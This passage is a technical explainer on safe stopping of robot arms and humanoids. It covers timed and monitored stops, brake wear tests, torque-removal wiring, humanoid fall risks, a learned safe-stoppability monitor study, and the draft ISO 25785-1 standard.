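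A 700 mm margin around the forbidden zone would take up most of the space an arm with a 1 m reach can use. Timed SS1 could need an even larger margin if the drive sped up. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², a tool that started at 1 m/s would be moving at 2 m/s after half a second and would already have travelled 750 mm. A timed stop therefore needs a speed limit that stays active until the arm is at rest.

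Ramp monitoring depends on the encoder and its coupling. If a faulty encoder reports a perfect deceleration while the arm keeps moving, the monitor removes torque only after the full 0.5 s, as in the timed version. The builder can claim the shorter stopping distance only with good evidence that both are reliable.

### Holding still with the motors on

An SS2 stop starts with the same request and deceleration. Once the arm is at rest, the monitor stores the joint angles and the drive holds the arm there. The drive, encoder and power supply must keep working for the arm to stay still. If a joint leaves a small permitted window, the monitor activates STO and the brakes, so those have to work too.

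Holding the arm still with powered motors lets it restart immediately, avoids brake wear and keeps it from sagging. But a person near the stopped arm still depends on the monitor and brakes to react quickly to a fault. With a window of 1 degree, the tool can move 17 mm at full reach before the monitor detects anything. If a drive fault accelerates the tool at 10 m/s² and the monitor and brakes react as before, the tool travels about 140 mm and reaches 0.7 m/s. Someone who has to reach into the gripper should wait until the motors have no torque.

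SS2 also makes a frozen encoder more dangerous. In an SS1 stop with ramp monitoring, an encoder stuck at one angle indicates a standstill, so the monitor removes torque early and the brakes stop the arm. In an SS2 stop the torque stays on, so the arm can move without any alarm.

### Gravity and worn brakes

Only friction holds the arm up after the motors lose torque and before the brakes close. Without friction, the tip of a uniform, outstretched arm would accelerate downwards at 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity, dropping 74 mm and reaching 1.5 m/s in 100 ms. Gearbox friction and motor inertia reduce the drop, so the builder should measure the actual drop. SS1 can avoid it by closing the brakes while the motors still hold the arm, but if ordinary drive software controls that overlap, the margin below the arm must still include the drop.

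As a brake wears, the braking distance of a falling arm grows by a larger percentage than the brake torque drops. Suppose gravity pulls on the shoulder joint with 100 N·m and a new brake supplies 200 N·m, which leaves 100 N·m to slow the arm. If wear reduces the brake torque to 140 N·m, only 40 N·m remains, and the braking distance is two and a half times as long. At 110 N·m it is ten times as long, although the brake can still hold the arm at rest. Checking only that a parked arm doesn't sink would therefore miss a brake that can barely slow a falling one.

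A better test loads the closed brake with more than the arm's weight. The drive might push downwards with an extra 50 N·m while the encoder shows whether the joint moves. The monitor itself should measure the motor current during the test, because otherwise the brake could appear to pass when the drive had applied only 5 N·m. The monitor should also block motion when a test is overdue, so that the task controller can't postpone it.

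A policy that repeatedly triggers safety stops can wear out the robot's brakes. Many robot brakes are holding brakes, which can make only a limited number of stops from full speed. If a brake could make 5,000 such stops and the policy broke the speed limit every hour, immediate STO would wear it out in about seven months. With SS1, the drive normally stops the joint before the brake closes, so the brake has to absorb the arm's energy only when the drive fails to slow the arm.

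### Separate paths for removing torque

The STO circuit's two shut-off paths can share a cable or connector. If damaged insulation connects both permission wires to a 24-volt line, the drive keeps receiving permission after the monitor has withdrawn it. To detect this, the monitor can switch off each output in turn for about a millisecond and check whether the wire stays at 24 volts. The drive's input ignores such a short gap. Because the monitor tests the outputs one at a time, it can also detect a short circuit between the two wires.

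A contactor in the mains supply adds a path outside the drive, but it acts slowly because the drive's capacitors store energy. Capacitors of 2,000 microfarads at 320 volts hold:

½ × 0.002 × 320² ≈ 102 joules

Ignoring losses, the energy stored in the capacitors could accelerate a 20 kg mass from rest to 3.2 m/s after the contactor opens. The contactor is still a useful backup for a long standstill. For a fast stop, the second path has to act between the capacitors and the motor, or on the transistors' switching signals.

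If one transistor feeds all six of a robot's brake coils and fails in the "on" state, every brake stays open. Two switches in series prevent this, provided the monitor controls at least one of them and the task controller can't bypass that one.

### When removing power is dangerous

Cutting all power can bring an arm to rest safely but may also open the gripper and drop a heavy part. A spring-closed gripper keeps its hold without electricity. A vacuum gripper can use a non-return valve and a reserve tank, although leaks limit how long it holds. For the arm to have a safe state that needs no software, the brakes must also be strong enough for the arm and its heaviest load together.

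Cutting the power is not a safe way to stop a two-legged humanoid that is standing or walking. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that a humanoid needs power to balance and control its joints, so it collapses without power, possibly onto someone. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that such a robot "can fall over and crush you".

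Stopping a humanoid requires a balance controller that processes the robot's tilt and joint angles and commands the leg motors many times a second. On many recent humanoids, that controller is a neural network. The monitor was meant to make safety independent of such software, but it now needs that software to bring the robot to a safe state.

Faults that are harmless on an arm also become dangerous. Suppose a humanoid has 12 leg joints and each joint's drive fails once in 100,000 hours, and any failure makes the robot fall:

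12 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ falls per hour

That is about one fall a year in continuous operation, or 120 times the upper limit for PL d. On the example arm, drives that went dead would only interrupt production.

The rule that an uncertified signal may always trigger a stop no longer holds, because an unnecessary stop can itself cause injury. The Robotics Institute notes that moving to a neutral pose can be risky if the robot is holding an object, standing on a slippery surface or surrounded by people.

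### How developers stop their humanoids

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the stopping system of Digit, its warehouse humanoid, developed. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, and the robot cut power if it lost communication with that controller. This is good practice on a robot arm, but it made Digit fall.

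Agility next put a safety controller on the robot and added a category 1 stop, which is also triggered when communication is lost. The Robot Report says the controller's safety functions meet PL d. That rating doesn't establish how reliably the robot balances while it stops. Agility considered the design insufficient to protect people nearby and has kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers.

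When the time allowed for a category 1 stop runs out, the monitor can always remove torque from a robot arm. A humanoid that is still upright will fall if torque is removed, but leaving the power on means relying on a controller that has already missed its deadline. The designer has to decide in advance which is worse, and the answer may depend on whether a person is close enough to be hit if the robot falls.

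Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot avoids people, stops or sits down when they approach. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, a separate safety controller triggers these responses. Sitting makes sense if the robot can stay seated without power, but it has to balance on the way down. A buyer should ask which software controls that movement, because a separate trigger doesn't make the movement itself independent of the task controller.

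Detecting the person also depends on software. Digit 5 uses AI algorithms and several vision-based sensors, and Agility plans to run the detection on NVIDIA's IGX Thor. The company says such AI needs measured performance, a way to detect its own failures, and monitoring after delivery. Early access is due in the first half of 2027, so the design does not yet have a long record of commercial use.

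Mint reports, citing the founder of Neura Robotics, that if a knee joint stops responding on the company's 80 kg 4NE1, the robot tries to regain its balance and collapses onto itself if it can't.

### Predicting whether a humanoid can still stop

If stopping is safe only from some states, the monitor needs to know whether the robot is in one of them. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict this. Their fallback controller brings a humanoid to an upright stance with its arms in a default position. For each state x, the network estimates:

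V(x) = probability that the fallback reaches this stance in time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation

The researchers tested the method, called PRISM, on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The robot took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and put it down. The training worked as follows:

1. They recorded the robot's states during the task.
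2. They loaded sampled states into a simulator and started the fallback from each one.
3. They labelled a state safe if the simulated robot reached the stance without an accident, and unsafe otherwise.
4. They trained the network on these labels and found where it made its largest errors.
5. They recorded new runs, sampled similar states more densely and repeated the training.

Concentrating on difficult states reduced the amount of data needed. The first three rows of the table are simulation experiments, and the last two use recordings from the real robot.

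| Training method | Runs | Labelled states | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, simulation | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Uniform sampling, simulation | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Uniform sampling, simulation | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| PRISM, real robot | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Uniform sampling, real robot | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

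The real-robot test used five new runs. Its labels also came from simulated stops, so it measures agreement with the simulator and doesn't show that the physical robot would have stopped safely. Most unsafe labels in the simulation experiments came from the upper body hitting something while the legs stood still. The results are therefore more informative about reaching near a conveyor than about losing balance while walking.

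Floor friction also affected recognition of unsafe states, which fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when Sun and colleagues increased friction beyond the usual training range. High friction keeps the feet from slipping slightly, so a sudden stop can tip the robot over. Changes in joint damping or motor control had almost no effect.

A more cautious decision threshold catches more unsafe states but also rejects more safe ones. At the most cautious setting in the simulation, the network recognised 99.4% of unsafe states and wrongly rejected 38% of safe ones. A robot that stopped at every false alarm would get little work done.

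Sun and colleagues' weakest claim is that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2. SIL 2 allows up to one failure in a hundred demands only for safety functions that are needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, the limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the robot entered an unsafe state once an hour, missing 0.6% of them would give about 0.006 failures per hour, 6,000 times the limit. A SIL also sets requirements for the hardware and the development process, and a network's accuracy can't show that these are met.

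The arrangement has little independence from learned software because the researchers trained the task policy, the fallback controller and the monitor. The monitor's predictions apply only to the fallback controller that produced its labels, so retraining that controller would require new labels. The robot also needs power to hold its final stance, so the stop resembles SS2. The Robotics Institute describes attaching the robot to a support harness before operators switch it off.

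PRISM is still useful as an extra layer. It currently alerts a human operator, and Sun suggests that a robot could use it to spend less time in risky states. That would help most if the robot acted before V(x) became low, since a stop triggered in an unstoppable state is likely to fail.

### The unfinished standard

No published ISO standard covers these robots in industry. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

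ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill the gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled balancing robots, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into applications.

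By June 2026 the project had reached the committee-draft stage. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported in September that the committee was still reviewing the draft and that ISO's member countries would vote on it afterward. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*, Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 gave May 2028 as the approximate publication date and said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. Until the standard is published, a builder can follow the drafts but can't claim conformity with a finished standard.

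Research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, including ways to handle falls, while fewer dealt with standards.

### What each option keeps independent

A builder who can't simply cut the power has four main options.

| Option | What must work when the task controller fails | Independence that remains |
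|---|---|---|
| Certified fallback controller | The balance program, its computer and sensors, the leg drives and the battery | Separate from the policy's software, but it shares at least the motors and usually the drives and battery |
| Mechanical support | A harness, a frame or a base that is stable without power | Nearly complete, because no software has to balance the robot |
| Separation from people | A fence with a locked gate, or certified sensors that keep people far enough away | Complete for a strong fence. Sensors must be separate from the policy's perception. |
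| Accepting a fall | The power cut, and a body that limits the impact | Torque removal stays independent, but people are safe only outside the area of the fall |

A certified fallback controller keeps the robot most useful but is the hardest option to justify. It could be a short program that only lowers the robot into a crouch, using its own processor and tilt sensor. That would remove the dependence on the policy, but a failed leg drive or an empty battery could still prevent the crouch. The monitor would have to keep enough charge in reserve for the crouch and stop the work before a drive overheated.

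Mechanical support best preserves the original arrangement. A humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base can be stopped with STO and brakes, like the example arm, provided its load can't tip the base. A harness is practical in a laboratory but not in a warehouse aisle.

The distance between the robot and a person has to allow for the whole fall. Suppose a robot as tall as Digit 5 (1.81 m) topples like a rigid pole from a lean of 5 degrees. It reaches the ground after about 1.3 s, during which a person walking towards it covers 2.1 m. Adding the robot's height to that distance, the monitor would have to cut the power while the person was still at least 3.9 m away, plus allowances for the sensors and for any forward speed of the robot. A fence that the robot can't fall over or through makes this calculation unnecessary.

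Letting the robot fall makes sense inside that empty space. The monitor can then use STO as it does on the arm, without relying on any balance software, although the fall damages the robot. A body that folds up as it collapses would need less room than a rigid pole, but the builder would have to show this with drop tests from walking, carrying and reaching poses.
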